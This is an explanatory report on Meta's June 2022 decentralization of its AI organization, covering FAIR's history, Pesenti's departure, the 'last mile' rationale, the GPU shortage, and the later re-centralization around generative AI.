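# Meta's June 2022 reorganization of its AI teams

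## How was AI organized at Meta before June 2022?

Before June 2022, Meta had a central AI organization, Meta AI, which combined a research laboratory, FAIR, with applied teams that built AI into existing products. Jérôme Pesenti, a vice president, had run it since 2018. On 2 June 2022, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, announced in a post that the company would break up Meta AI (Meta, 2022). The applied teams went to the groups whose products they served, FAIR went to the research unit of Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division, and Pesenti left the company.

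The company, called Facebook until October 2021, had built that organization over eight and a half years and had changed the relationship between its researchers and its products more than once.

### A research lab in a product company

On 9 December 2013, as Drobnis reported in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Facebook announced that Yann LeCun of New York University would head a new AI laboratory. LeCun had developed the convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns from examples to recognize images, while he was at Bell Labs. He kept his professorship part-time, and Facebook began building a team in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). The lab took the name Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. (In 2022 Meta kept the initials and changed the first word to "Fundamental".)

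Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, had pushed for the lab, although Facebook had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product, Kahn reported in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (2020). In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had offered him more or less a free hand. He argued that top researchers come only to a lab that has ambitious long-term goals, gives them some freedom and publishes its work openly. FAIR then had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers.

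LeCun set a goal of human-like intelligence. Meta's *AI Research* page likewise describes FAIR's aim as building systems with human-level intelligence by working on long-term academic problems. When it announced a Paris branch, Facebook (2015) described a more everyday purpose of helping people sort through the growing mass of text, pictures and video on its services. The two aims could coexist as long as the long-term work also produced useful things, and early on it did. In June 2014 Facebook published a paper on DeepFace, a system that recognized faces with more than 97 percent accuracy, and later used it to tag people in photos automatically.

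A separate group, Applied Machine Learning (AML), did much of the work of putting AI into service. One of its teams, Language Technology, ran the service behind the button that translates posts written in a foreign language. By the time of the Popular Science article, the service covered 493 translation directions (English to French and French to English count as two) and had 330 million users. The team collaborated with FAIR but developed and released its software on its own.

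AML did not exist when LeCun arrived. He pushed for it because he had seen a research lab and an applied group work well together at AT&T. In Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, an interview from his years as FAIR's director, he called AML a victim of its own success because so many groups wanted its machine-learning platforms that it moved away from FAIR. Years before Bosworth's announcement, Facebook responded by shifting much of the AI work to the product groups and turning AML back toward development close to research.

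### One head for research and products

In January 2018 Facebook put FAIR and AML under Pesenti, an outside hire who had been chief technology officer of IBM's Big Data group and then chief executive of BenevolentTech, an AI start-up. LeCun gave up the day-to-day running of FAIR and became chief AI scientist. He kept control of the lab's research direction, but he and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of AML, now reported to Pesenti, who reported to Schroepfer.

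LeCun told Quartz that the company had needed someone to "basically oversee all the AI at Facebook", from research through development to the connection with products. FAIR and AML had both reported to Schroepfer until then, but LeCun said Schroepfer no longer had the time because so many of the company's systems now relied on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). This explanation implies no failure by either group. LeCun was describing a change that ended his own management role, but he said he was "quite happy" to hand over the supervision of more than a hundred researchers.

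The change also moved AML's infrastructure staff into Facebook's infrastructure division. Many people at AML had already worked with that division to make sure Facebook's servers could translate, tag and rank fast enough. Those who stayed in AML were to work more closely with FAIR to bring its research into Facebook, Instagram and Oculus, the company's virtual-reality business. In SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook*, Pesenti said he would both keep AI research advancing and make Facebook's products "more intelligent, useful and meaningful".

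### What the central organization did

Pesenti gave his fullest public account of the organization in a June 2020 interview with the investor Matt Turck, *Facebook as an AI company*. He said his team worked with product groups on moderation, ranking, commerce and augmented reality; built software systems for the company and for outside developers; and did research in FAIR and a separate applied research team. Turck had read that FAIR alone had 300 researchers in eight offices. Pesenti would not give a number but said that was roughly right.

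He also said that Facebook had more machine-learning engineers outside his team than inside it, many of them in the product groups. His team did most of the AI research but not most of the engineering, so the organization that Meta broke up in June 2022 was only partly centralized.

Content moderation shows how Facebook combined research and product work. The company had 30,000 human moderators in 2020, far too few to review billions of items a day, so software found and removed much of the prohibited content. Researchers first trained a general language model, XLM-R, on about a hundred languages at once. Engineers then trained it further for particular tasks, such as spotting hate speech or bullying. The company was also moving toward analyzing all parts of a post (the text, the image or video, the person posting) in one network, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be abusive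 together. Once fact-checkers had flagged a misleading item, another system searched for near-copies, including versions edited to avoid detection.

Facebook and Instagram used ranking models to choose which posts and advertisements people saw when they opened the apps. Pesenti's team built image recognition that could identify a specific product in a customer's photo, even if the product was partly hidden, so that small shops could tag it for sale.

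Asked by Kahn what FAIR had contributed commercially, Pesenti named four things:

- PyTorch, a software framework for building neural networks, which Facebook used for most of its own machine learning and gave away free;
- a computer vision system that detects and classifies objects in images;
- automatic translation;
- RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook used to moderate hate speech and bullying, including in languages such as Burmese that offer little digital text to train on.

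The list comes from the man who ran the organization, and it includes no figures. Schroepfer, who had championed FAIR, similarly said that the lab had delivered "a whole bunch of things that are in production". Neither man was neutral, but PyTorch at least had many users outside the company. Pesenti told Turck that openness made business sense because Facebook did not sell AI, so it lost little by sharing its tools and gained whenever outsiders improved them.

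The table below lists the organization's teams as of early 2022. The descriptions draw on Bosworth's post and *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a news summary of the break-up.

| Team | Work before June 2022 |
|---|---|
| FAIR | Fundamental AI research, with open publication |
| AI Platform | Bosworth did not describe its work separately; the name fits the shared software, such as PyTorch, that Pesenti had described in 2020 |
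| AI for Product | Protection of users, recommendations, advertising and commerce |
| AI4AR | Tools for augmented and virtual reality, such as Builder Bot, a demonstration in which spoken commands create things in a virtual world |
| Responsible AI | Reducing bias in the company's models |

AI4AR was a recent addition, and Responsible AI had begun as an initiative inside the other teams. Bosworth wrote that the applied teams, inspired by FAIR and others in the industry, had developed techniques that improved the products and protected their users.

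### Pesenti's view of general intelligence

Two of Facebook's rivals, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, organized their research around the explicit goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental tasks. Pesenti told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." In May 2020, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Pesenti tweeted that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that nobody was close to matching human intelligence, Fox News reported.

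Part of his argument to Turck was that human intelligence is not general. He said it is specific to our world and fitted to survival on this planet, so a machine that matched it would not necessarily be able to solve every problem or keep improving itself. He also thought that talk of distant superintelligence drew attention away from existing defects in AI systems, such as bias and a lack of robustness. He preferred narrower research goals, such as software that transfers a skill from one task to another or learns from less data.

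Pesenti still supported ambitious research. He told Turck that he was pushing his team to find out what larger models could do, although he thought that tenfold growth every year could not last. LeCun never dropped the laboratory's founding aim. At a Meta event in February 2022, he sketched how to build human-level AI around "world models", a system's internal models of how the world works. The laboratory pursued this long-range goal under Pesenti, who disliked the term "AGI" and spoke more readily of systems the company could use. Schroepfer, above them both, said that he judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, but with more patience than he would give a product team. By May 2025, the company had adopted the term Pesenti rejected and had a unit named AGI Foundations, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025).

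### The pressures of 2021 and 2022

The products that relied on this work came under strain in 2021. In September the Wall Street Journal published a series on the company's struggles with Covid-19 misinformation and human trafficking on its services, which added to the demand for better moderation software. Wagner reported in *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down* (2021) that the company warned that month that Apple's new limits on data collection by mobile apps would hurt its third-quarter results, and its shares fell 4 percent in a day. Apple had begun to require apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook's advertising business used AI and such data to choose which ads to show each person.

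TikTok competed with Meta for people's time. Its feed chose short videos by predicted interest and depended much less on whom a person knew. Competing with it made Meta's recommendation models more important, which were part of AI for Product's work. It is reasonable to infer that pressure from Apple and TikTok made Meta's leaders impatient to get new AI into the feed and the ad system, though Bosworth mentions neither in his post.

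The company's strategy was shifting toward the metaverse, Zuckerberg's term for shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets or glasses. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta to mark the change. The AI organization soon adopted the theme, and Meta's *Inside the Lab* (2022), published on 23 February, presented its research as the source of breakthroughs that would "power the metaverse". But several of the projects it featured had no special connection with virtual worlds, including a translation system for all written languages, a tool that explains how Instagram ranks posts, and TorchRec, a software library for recommendation systems.

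The metaverse also affected who was in charge. On 22 September 2021 Schroepfer announced that he would step down as chief technology officer in 2022. Wagner described overseeing the AI organization as his most central role. Zuckerberg chose Bosworth to succeed Schroepfer. According to Ball, in *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*, Bosworth joined Facebook in 2006, built the original News Feed, later ran the advertising product group, and set up Reality Labs in 2017. He knew the products that used AI most heavily, but for the past few years he had worked on headsets and glasses. NZ Herald reported that insiders took his rise as a sign that Zuckerberg was serious about virtual reality.

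Zuckerberg (2021) told employees in *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* that Bosworth would keep leading Reality Labs after becoming chief technology officer, and that "a few other groups" would join his team. He called all of this foundational to building the metaverse. He did not name the AI organization among those groups, but ITPro's *Andrew Bosworth to replace Mike Schroepfer as Facebook CTO* listed AI among the new chief technology officer's responsibilities. When Bosworth took over in 2022, he oversaw both Pesenti's organization and Reality Labs, a hardware division with its own research unit.

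## What changed in June 2022, and what reasons did Meta give?

In Meta's post of 2 June 2022, Bosworth described the break-up as "a new decentralized organizational structure for Meta AI". He named five teams and said that four of them would move to new parts of the company.

| Team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Meta AI | Social Impact |
| AI for Product | Meta AI | Product engineering |
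| AI4AR | Meta AI | The XR ("extended reality") team in Reality Labs |
| FAIR | Meta AI | Reality Labs Research |
| AI Platform | Meta AI | No destination given |

### Where the teams went

AI for Product, which built models for the feed and ads, moved into the organization that ran those services. AI4AR similarly joined the XR team. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, that team oversaw the Oculus headsets and Spark AR, Meta's software for augmented-reality effects.

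The Responsible AI team joined a group that built tools for nonprofits, even though the team worked on bias in Meta's models, most of which now belonged to other groups. Bosworth gave no reason for the move. Meta later split the team between its generative AI and infrastructure units, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

Bosworth praised AI Platform's past work but did not include the team in his list of moves. The best evidence of where it went concerns PyTorch, the framework that Pesenti's organization had developed. A 2024 job advertisement, Meta's *Software Engineering Manager, PyTorch MTIA Frameworks*, lists the PyTorch organization under "AI Infra" (AI infrastructure). AI Platform, or at least the part that looked after PyTorch, therefore probably joined the infrastructure engineers, as some of AML's staff had in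 2018. This is an inference, and PyTorch could have moved at any time in the two years after the break-up. If it is right, Meta kept its shared software in one place while it dispersed the teams that used it.

FAIR joined Reality Labs Research, a research unit inside a hardware division, rather than a product group. Bosworth called it a new "pillar" of the unit and said it would keep its mission and charter of fundamental breakthroughs, open science and broad collaboration. LeCun gave the same assurance, according to TechLife's *Meta AI's Strategic Transformation*. He explained that Reality Labs Research, under Michael Abrash, was a broad research organization that would now also cover AI. Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes would manage FAIR's work, and LeCun would help set its strategy.

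FAIR kept its charter, but the reorganization separated it from applied teams in Meta AI, which moved to the product groups. LeCun said those teams had turned many of FAIR's results into technology the company could deploy. Until June 2022, FAIR researchers and the engineers who might put their results into service worked under the same vice president, but afterwards most of them worked in different parts of the company.

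### What the product groups had to promise

When AI teams belong to product groups, a manager who has to raise advertising revenue this quarter will be tempted to put every specialist on small improvements to the current ad system, leaving nobody to work on its replacement. To guard against this, Bosworth set the condition that product groups "must invest in a balanced portfolio" that supported existing systems and also advanced the state of the art. The teams responsible for bringing new AI and good practice into each product would be called AI Innovation Centers.

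Bosworth did not say what counted as balanced. The post sets no minimum share of staff or money for longer-term work and no penalty for a group that ignored the condition. He also did not say whether the AI Innovation Centers would be new units, though his wording suggests they were existing teams under a new name.

The other safeguard was a cross-functional AI leadership team under Pineau, which would "evaluate our progress in AI across the entire company". Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* says its members were AI leads who would report to her. The Decoder's *Meta repositions itself in AI, making it the heart of the business* says the team would also manage development, but Bosworth mentioned only evaluation. He did not announce a budget for the team, measures of progress, or any power to move people or stop a project.

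Meta may have had such rules internally, since a company would not normally publish them in a blog post. Under the published terms, Pineau could tell a product group that it was neglecting long-term work but could not make it change its plans. She also had to help run a research lab, which was in a different division from most of the products she was supposed to assess.

### The "last mile"

Bosworth credited Pesenti with finding that centralization gave the company leverage in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI into products as deeply as it hoped. Bosworth wrote that centralized approaches reach their limits "when the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". The last mile is the work of turning a model that does well in tests into one that runs every day inside an app.

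Suppose, for example, that a central team builds a new model for ranking short videos, and in tests people watch 2 percent more. The central team has met its goal. The product team still has to connect the model to live data, find three times as much computing power as the old model needed, and retune the notification and advertising systems that use its scores. Then it has to keep the model running around the clock. If all this takes six engineers half a year, a product team with its own launches may well postpone the model, even though the company as a whole would gain from it.

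If the model's builders work for a product team, such as the video team, one manager sees both how much the model improves the product and how much its hardware costs. She might ask for a simpler model that gives most of the improvement on existing hardware, and the builders would learn the hardware limit at the start of the project. But even if the same model could also rank posts or goods for sale, the video team has little reason to spend months making it usable by other teams.

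Pesenti's later account supports part of Bosworth's argument. In *Jerome Pesenti*, an interview that the software company Weights & Biases published in December 2022, he said that his organization had never fully solved the problem of running AI systems at Facebook's scale. He gave the example of a speech recognition system with 20 other systems depending on it, where an engineer who changes the speech model somehow has to test the last of the 20. He also said that engineers cannot always reproduce a model's odd behavior, and that tenfold growth every year kept breaking their earlier assumptions. These problems are largely technical, though, and would remain after the engineers moved into a product group.

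Pesenti also gave a reason to doubt that much of the work had stalled before reaching products. He said his team had grown to a few thousand people, and that the return on its work for advertising and recommendations had justified its entire budget several times over. He offered no figures and was describing his own record. But if he was even roughly right, a central team had already brought a great deal of AI into the products that earned the money, including some of the work Bosworth was now moving. The case for moving that work then depends on whether product groups could adopt AI faster or use it more deeply. Bosworth wrote that he believed they would adopt new technology faster, but he gave no example of a model that had stalled on its way into a product.

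### What a central team is good for

PyTorch is the best example of work that a product group would probably not have done. When Pesenti arrived in 2018, Facebook had just decided to keep two frameworks, PyTorch and Caffe2, linked by a format called ONNX. He told Weights & Biases that he thought this was "a non-decision". He asked the team to choose one framework that outside developers would support. The team chose PyTorch, although it was not yet ready for products, and over the next four years the company moved almost everything from Caffe2 to PyTorch.

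The work had to keep PyTorch simple enough that outside researchers would still like it while making it reliable enough for Facebook's own services, and these aims conflicted. A migration like this takes time from every product group, and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the company, so probably no group would have volunteered to lead it.

Commentators in June 2022 disagreed about whether Meta still needed a central AI team. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* sided with the company. It argued that a central team is useful while a technology is new, because it can share lessons, set standards and build platforms for everyone, but that business units learn to manage the technology themselves as it matures. It cited Microsoft, which had moved its data and AI units into a business applications group in 2021, and Google, which had absorbed DeepMind's healthcare unit in 2018. It inferred from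 such cases that centralization had kept companies from making the most of their AI. Reorganizations are weak evidence for this because they show only what executives hoped would happen.

The maturity argument also fits some kinds of AI much better than others. Models that rank ads and posts had been in use for years, while large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, were at an earlier stage. Pesenti said in December 2022 that the new generative models were hard to control, and that bias in image generators ruled out simply putting them into production. Fortune (2024) later reported that product teams mostly wanted AI for specific jobs, such as recommending posts or removing fake accounts. If central teams are for young technologies, large language models were a good reason to keep one, but Bosworth made no separate provision for them.

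Erick Brethenoux, the lead AI analyst at the research firm Gartner, considered the reorganization a step backwards. Davis (2022), in *Why Enterprises Shouldn't Follow Meta's AI Example*, reported his surprise that such an advanced company would choose a structure his own clients had tried and abandoned. Brethenoux told Davis that the clients he considered most mature use a hybrid structure. They keep a central AI lab that reports to a corporate function, so that it stays neutral among the business units, and they give a steering committee real authority to choose its projects. The lab's experts spend six to twelve months in one business unit after another, carrying solutions from each to the next, then return to the lab for three to six months before going out again. Brethenoux said the variety also helps companies keep these experts.

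By that standard, Meta's plan left the central AI teams weak. FAIR now belonged to a hardware division, and Pineau's team was responsible for evaluation but had no stated authority over projects. However, Brethenoux drew on his experience with clients and gave no measurements, and rotating experts is most useful where business units have few of their own. Meta's product groups already had many machine-learning engineers and were doing more of this work every year, as Axios noted. Brethenoux also said that companies keep switching between central and dispersed structures, and in January 2024 Fortune reported that Zuckerberg was merging Meta's AI efforts again.

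### Pesenti's departure

Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had spent several months putting the plan in place, while Axios reported only that he "helped design" the new structure. Pesenti was to leave in mid-June, after helping with the early stages of the transition. The plan abolished the organization he had run, so his job could hardly have continued in the same form. Bosworth praised him warmly but gave no reason for his departure, and there is no evidence that Meta dismissed him.

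Six months later, Pesenti had not decided what to do next. He told Weights & Biases that he was kite-surfing and had gone back to writing code after about ten years as a manager. He wanted to pick one field that AI could change completely and was considering drug discovery, transportation and education. He said education interested him because it was "completely outgunned" in the competition for young people's attention.

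He chose education and founded Sizzle, an AI tutoring app that launched in August 2023. During the pandemic he had begun to want work with a clearer positive impact, according to Fore and Suarez (2023) in *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech*. He told them that his team's work had been very good for Meta's bottom line, but that "the jury's still out" on whether it made people's lives better. He had also become his children's main tutor during the pandemic, which Silicon Republic's *Former Meta VP says AI has 'thrown a wrench' in education* (2024) gives as another reason. He told Sarlin in *Sizzle AI and the Rise of the AI Study Companion* that his team at Meta had been very good at keeping people "hooked", and that he wanted to use the same techniques for something of clear value to them.

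Pesenti gave these reasons while promoting his new company. They better explain why he chose education than why he left Meta when he did, especially since education was still one of three options he was considering in December 2022.

### How the press read the move

The news came a day after Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's longtime chief operating officer, announced her own departure. Axios said the two events were unrelated and compared Meta with Google and Microsoft, which also wanted to spread AI through their businesses rather than leave it "locked away in research units".

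In The Verge, Heath's *Meta's head of AI to depart in group reorg* offered a more specific interpretation, connecting the changes with Meta's race to build the metaverse and to compete with TikTok. Heath noted that FAIR was joining a division that had already grown to more than 17,000 employees, and he described AI as critical to the hardware on which Meta's metaverse plans depended. In the nearer term, he wrote, AI was key to competing with TikTok's way of suggesting content. Moving FAIR and AI4AR to the division that was building the metaverse fits the first goal, and moving the recommendation teams to product engineering fits the second. Bosworth himself did not make this connection, so it is Heath's interpretation, though a plausible one.

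The Decoder called FAIR's transfer to the "Metaverse division" the biggest change and listed possible uses for AI there, from hand tracking in headsets to virtual clothes that adapt to the style of a virtual world. It also quoted a tweet in which Schroepfer, Bosworth's predecessor, described AI as the foundation of nearly everything that mattered at Meta, including recommendations, safety, revenue and, "increasingly", the metaverse.

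TechLife was more worried about the research and asked whether Meta would now tie it to revenue. That concern was most relevant to the applied teams, which now worked for the groups that ran the feed and the ads. It was less relevant to FAIR, whose new division was building hardware for a metaverse that did not yet exist.

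## Did the change bring AI into Meta's products faster?

Bosworth had predicted that product groups would adopt new AI faster than a central organization could deliver it. Over the next year and a half, Meta's feeds and ad system came to rely more heavily on AI, and people spent more time in its apps. But Meta was also replacing the hardware its models ran on, and its AI work had been slowed by a shortage of suitable chips that had little to do with who managed the engineers. Meta had no major generative AI product when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and three months later it began to bring its scattered teams back together.

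### Recommendations and viewing time

On 27 July 2022, eight weeks after the announcement, Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations from accounts people did not follow made up about 15 percent of a Facebook feed and slightly more of an Instagram feed. He expected both shares to more than double by the end of 2023 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call*, 2022). Morris (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg ignores objections*, described loud and sustained protests against this from Instagram users.

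By April 2023 the share had passed 20 percent of Facebook and Instagram feeds, and Meta (2023) put it at about 40 percent of everything people saw on Instagram. In October 2022 Dave Wehner, then the finance chief, said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022) that people were spending more time on both apps than a year earlier, in the United States and worldwide. Zuckerberg later credited AI recommendations with a rise of more than 24 percent in time spent on Instagram since the launch of Reels, the company's short-video format. In July 2023 Meta (2023) put the rise on Facebook at 7 percent. In the last quarter of 2023 people watched over 25 percent more video each day than a year before. Susan Li, Wehner's successor, attributed this to better ranking, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024).

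Meta reported these figures to its investors, and two of them cover periods that began before the reorganization. Meta was selling ads in Reels by 2021, and AI recommendations already made up 15 percent of the Facebook feed within two months of Bosworth's post. So some of the growth came while Pesenti still ran Meta AI.

The clearest improvement also came too early to be a result of the new structure. In the July 2022 call, Zuckerberg said that a large new recommendation model had raised viewing time in Facebook's Reels player by 15 percent. Engineers could hardly have designed, trained, tested and launched such a model in eight weeks, so they probably did most of the work under the old structure. Zuckerberg did not say which team built it. Many of the company's machine-learning engineers had always worked outside Pesenti's organization, so the model could have come from a product group,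 Meta AI or both.

### Advertising

Advertising results were much weaker at first. Ad revenue depends on the number of ads Meta shows and their average price, and these moved in opposite directions in the first year. The table shows changes from a year earlier.

| Quarter | Ads shown | Average price per ad | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | +15% | −14% | −1% |
| July–September 2022 | +17% | −18% | −4% |
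| October–December 2022 | +23% | −22% | −4% |
| January–March 2023 | +26% | −17% | +4% |
| October–December 2023 | +21% | +2% | +24% |

Better recommendations gave Meta more chances to show ads, but part of the extra viewing went to Reels, which earned less per minute than the feed. In October 2022 Zuckerberg said this shift was costing Meta more than $500 million a quarter. Advertisers were also spending less in a weak economy, and a strong dollar reduced the value of foreign sales. By February 2024 Reels was adding to revenue.

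Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) for the last quarter of 2022 provides the best evidence that AI improved the ads themselves. It reports that advertisers got over 20 percent more conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an ad) than a year earlier and paid less for each one. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023), an analyst asked Li whether advertisers were spending more as a result. She replied that it was "quite challenging" to measure this causally over a short period. She also attributed the growth in ads shown to the rise of Reels, changes in how many ads Meta placed in its apps, and greater use of the apps.

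Outsiders cannot attribute improvements in Meta's ads to a change in reporting lines, since even its finance chief could not link better ads to higher budgets. Several other things also changed in the same months. Apple's limits on tracking had been in force for a full year by the third quarter of 2022, which made comparisons with the previous year easier. In November 2022 Meta laid off about 11,000 people, and it then removed layers of management across the company. Meta (2024) reported that total revenue grew 16 percent in 2023, but advertisers based in China accounted for 5 percentage points of that growth. Li had earlier linked their spending to lower shipping costs and the easing of Covid restrictions.

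Meta had also decided before the reorganization to put more people and money into this work. On the call about its 2021 results, four months before Bosworth's announcement, Meta (2022) listed Reels, ads and AI among seven investment priorities that would get "a lot more talent and budget". With larger budgets, product groups would probably have put more AI into the feed under either structure.

A fairer test of Bosworth's prediction would compare, before and after June 2022, how long models took to go from a successful trial to full use. None of the figures Meta gave investors measures this.

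### The hardware shortage

When an analyst asked in February 2023 why recommendations had improved, Zuckerberg cited larger models that needed more computation, and a move from CPUs to GPUs. CPUs (central processing units) are the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers. GPUs (graphics processing units) cost more but perform many calculations at once, which suits neural networks much better.

Meta had made this move late. *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (Paul, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a Reuters investigation published on 25 April, was based on company statements, an internal memo and anonymous interviews with 12 people familiar with the changes. According to the report, Zuckerberg spent five hours reviewing the company's computing capacity with his senior executives at the end of the summer of 2022. In the memo, dated 20 September, the new head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan,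 wrote that Meta had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for developing AI, and that it would have to change the design of its data centers and its software.

Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs. It had also begun using a chip of its own design for inference, when a trained model makes predictions or answers requests. Two sources told Reuters that by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than a system built around GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models. Executives cancelled a plan to deploy the chip widely in 2022 and, according to one source, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year instead. Meta declined to comment on the order or the chip's performance.

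Meta's existing data centers were not suited to GPUs, which draw more power and give off more heat than CPUs and have to sit close together on a very fast network. The data centers needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, as well as liquid cooling, so Meta had to redesign them entirely. It paused or cancelled planned construction in four places. Quarterly capital spending rose by about $4 billion, to nearly double its 2021 level. In October 2022 Wehner told investors that AI capacity accounted for substantially all of the growth in capital spending planned for 2023.

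Four of Reuters' sources said that the lack of capacity had slowed Meta's use of AI against its two most pressing threats, TikTok and Apple's privacy changes. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill disputed the general picture, saying that the company had a proven record of building advanced infrastructure at scale. But in February 2024, Zuckerberg conceded to investors that Meta had at first built too few GPU clusters for Reels.

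This evidence weakens Bosworth's "last mile" argument, which treated the distance between central AI teams and product teams as the main obstacle. An engineer who moved from Meta AI to a video team in June 2022 still depended on the same data centers, and her new manager could not supply GPUs for a new ranking model if Meta did not have them. Janardhan also wanted better tools and workflows, which, like PyTorch before them, no single product group was likely to build. Bosworth could still have been right that distance caused delays, because Reuters' account suggests only that it was not the most expensive problem to fix.

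Meta also began to fix the hardware problem before it reorganized. In Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) for the first quarter of 2023, Zuckerberg said he had asked for ambitious plans for AI capacity "a couple of years ago", which would have been around 2021. He added that Meta was "no longer behind" in building its AI infrastructure. Much of the improvement in feeds and ads after June 2022 could therefore have come from those earlier orders and plans.

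The hardware overhaul and the June announcement were probably connected. Reuters wrote that executives began reorganizing Meta's AI units in the spring of 2022 and named two new heads of engineering, including Janardhan. The timing fits Bosworth's plan, which Pesenti had spent several months preparing, but Reuters did not name the June announcement.

Reuters reported that more than a dozen executives left during a "months-long upheaval" in which nearly all the leadership of AI infrastructure changed. It based the count on LinkedIn profiles and one source. Some may have left over the failed chip or for personal reasons, but the product groups were still taking on more AI work while the organization that supplied their computers was losing most of its experienced leaders.

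### Generative AI and the return to a central group

Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, was a harder test of the 2022 reorganization than recommendation models were, because no existing Meta product depended on it.

Four of Reuters' sources said Meta did not make generative products a priority until after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. FAIR had been publishing prototypes since late 2021, but the company was not trying to turn them into products. In February 2023, Li said of Meta's computing power that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels".

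Carvill replied that different teams at Meta had been building generative products for more than a year, and that the work had sped up since ChatGPT's arrival. This answers the charge that Meta had done nothing, but the work was spread over several teams and had produced no major release. That is roughly what one would expect if each product group developed AI for its own needs and none had much reason to use scarce GPUs for a chatbot.

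The structure was only one possible cause, though. According to the summary in *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, *The Wall Street Journal* also blamed staff turnover, misaligned priorities, a shortage of processing power and caution after earlier controversies. A central organization with too few GPUs and the same priorities might have been just as slow.

On 27 February 2023 Zuckerberg announced "a new top-level product group" for generative AI (Barinka, 2023, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, led the group and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, the group would combine Meta's generative AI work so that researchers' language and image models reached Facebook, Instagram and the metaverse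 projects sooner. It would start with creative tools and later develop "AI personas" to help people.

The goal was almost the same as Bosworth's in June 2022, but less than nine months after dispersing its AI specialists, Meta put one important kind of AI, generative AI, under a single head again. This only partly reversed the 2022 change, because the ranking and ad teams stayed where they were and researchers outside the new group continued their long-term work. Meta also kept Bosworth's idea that the people who build AI should work close to its users, by making GenAI a product group rather than a research organization.

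A shared team made economic sense for generative AI. Two people familiar with the group told Reuters that it was concentrating on a foundation model, a large general model that engineers can adapt to different products. Training one is expensive, but the same model can answer questions in WhatsApp, write advertisements and help businesses reply to customers. If each product group had trained its own, Meta would have paid for much of the same work several times. Running the models was also expensive. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2023 that each image or chat reply cost cents or fractions of a cent, which adds up quickly with billions of users.

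In the autumn of 2023, Meta launched an assistant, confusingly named Meta AI, and AI Studio, a tool for making AI characters. By the end of the year, it had made the assistant fully available in the United States and was testing more than 20 other generative features in its apps. The GenAI group probably helped, but it also had advantages the scattered teams lacked in 2022, including far more GPUs and close attention from Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

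In May 2025 Meta split its large AI organization into smaller teams, again hoping to speed up product development, so it had not settled on central control as the faster method either. Axios quoted a memo in which Cox said the new structure would give each organization "more ownership" and reduce its dependence on other teams. Bosworth had made much the same case three years earlier.

### What happened to Responsible AI

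The Responsible AI team, which Bosworth had sent to Social Impact, stayed together for about 17 months. (It was separate from the Responsible Innovation team, which considered the possible harms of Meta's products and which Meta closed in September 2022, as Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported.)

In November 2023 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and that most of the staff would join the generative AI team. The rest went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. A Meta spokesperson said the company would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". The company also said the team's members would keep working in their new groups to prevent harms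 from AI, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*.

The move followed Bosworth's reasoning more consistently than his own choice of Social Impact. In the generative AI team, the specialists could find a problem while a model was still in training, when it is usually easier to correct. But they now worked for managers whose main job was releasing generative products, and those managers could overrule them without anyone outside the group knowing. The transfer also probably left fewer specialists to look for bias in the older ranking and ad models, which still determined much of what more than three billion people saw on Meta's apps each day.

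## What happened to FAIR after it joined Reality Labs?

FAIR spent about 19 months in Reality Labs, until January 2024. During that time it released Llama, the language model that restored Meta's standing in generative AI, and lost many of the people who had built it. Fortune later blamed the move for a wave of departures, but several well-known researchers had left before June 2022, and the best-documented dispute inside the lab was over computing power.

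### Did the move drive researchers away?

Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, wrote that Meta had folded FAIR into Reality Labs by 2022, "prompting many FAIR researchers to leave". She had spoken to seven former Meta employees and may have heard this from people who were there. But she named nobody who left for this reason, and did not say how many left in 2022 or when. Of the former FAIR researchers she quoted anonymously, one had left in 2021 and another in 2023. Her figures are for later years. More than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors left within six months of its publication in February 2023, and at least eight top researchers left in the year before her article.

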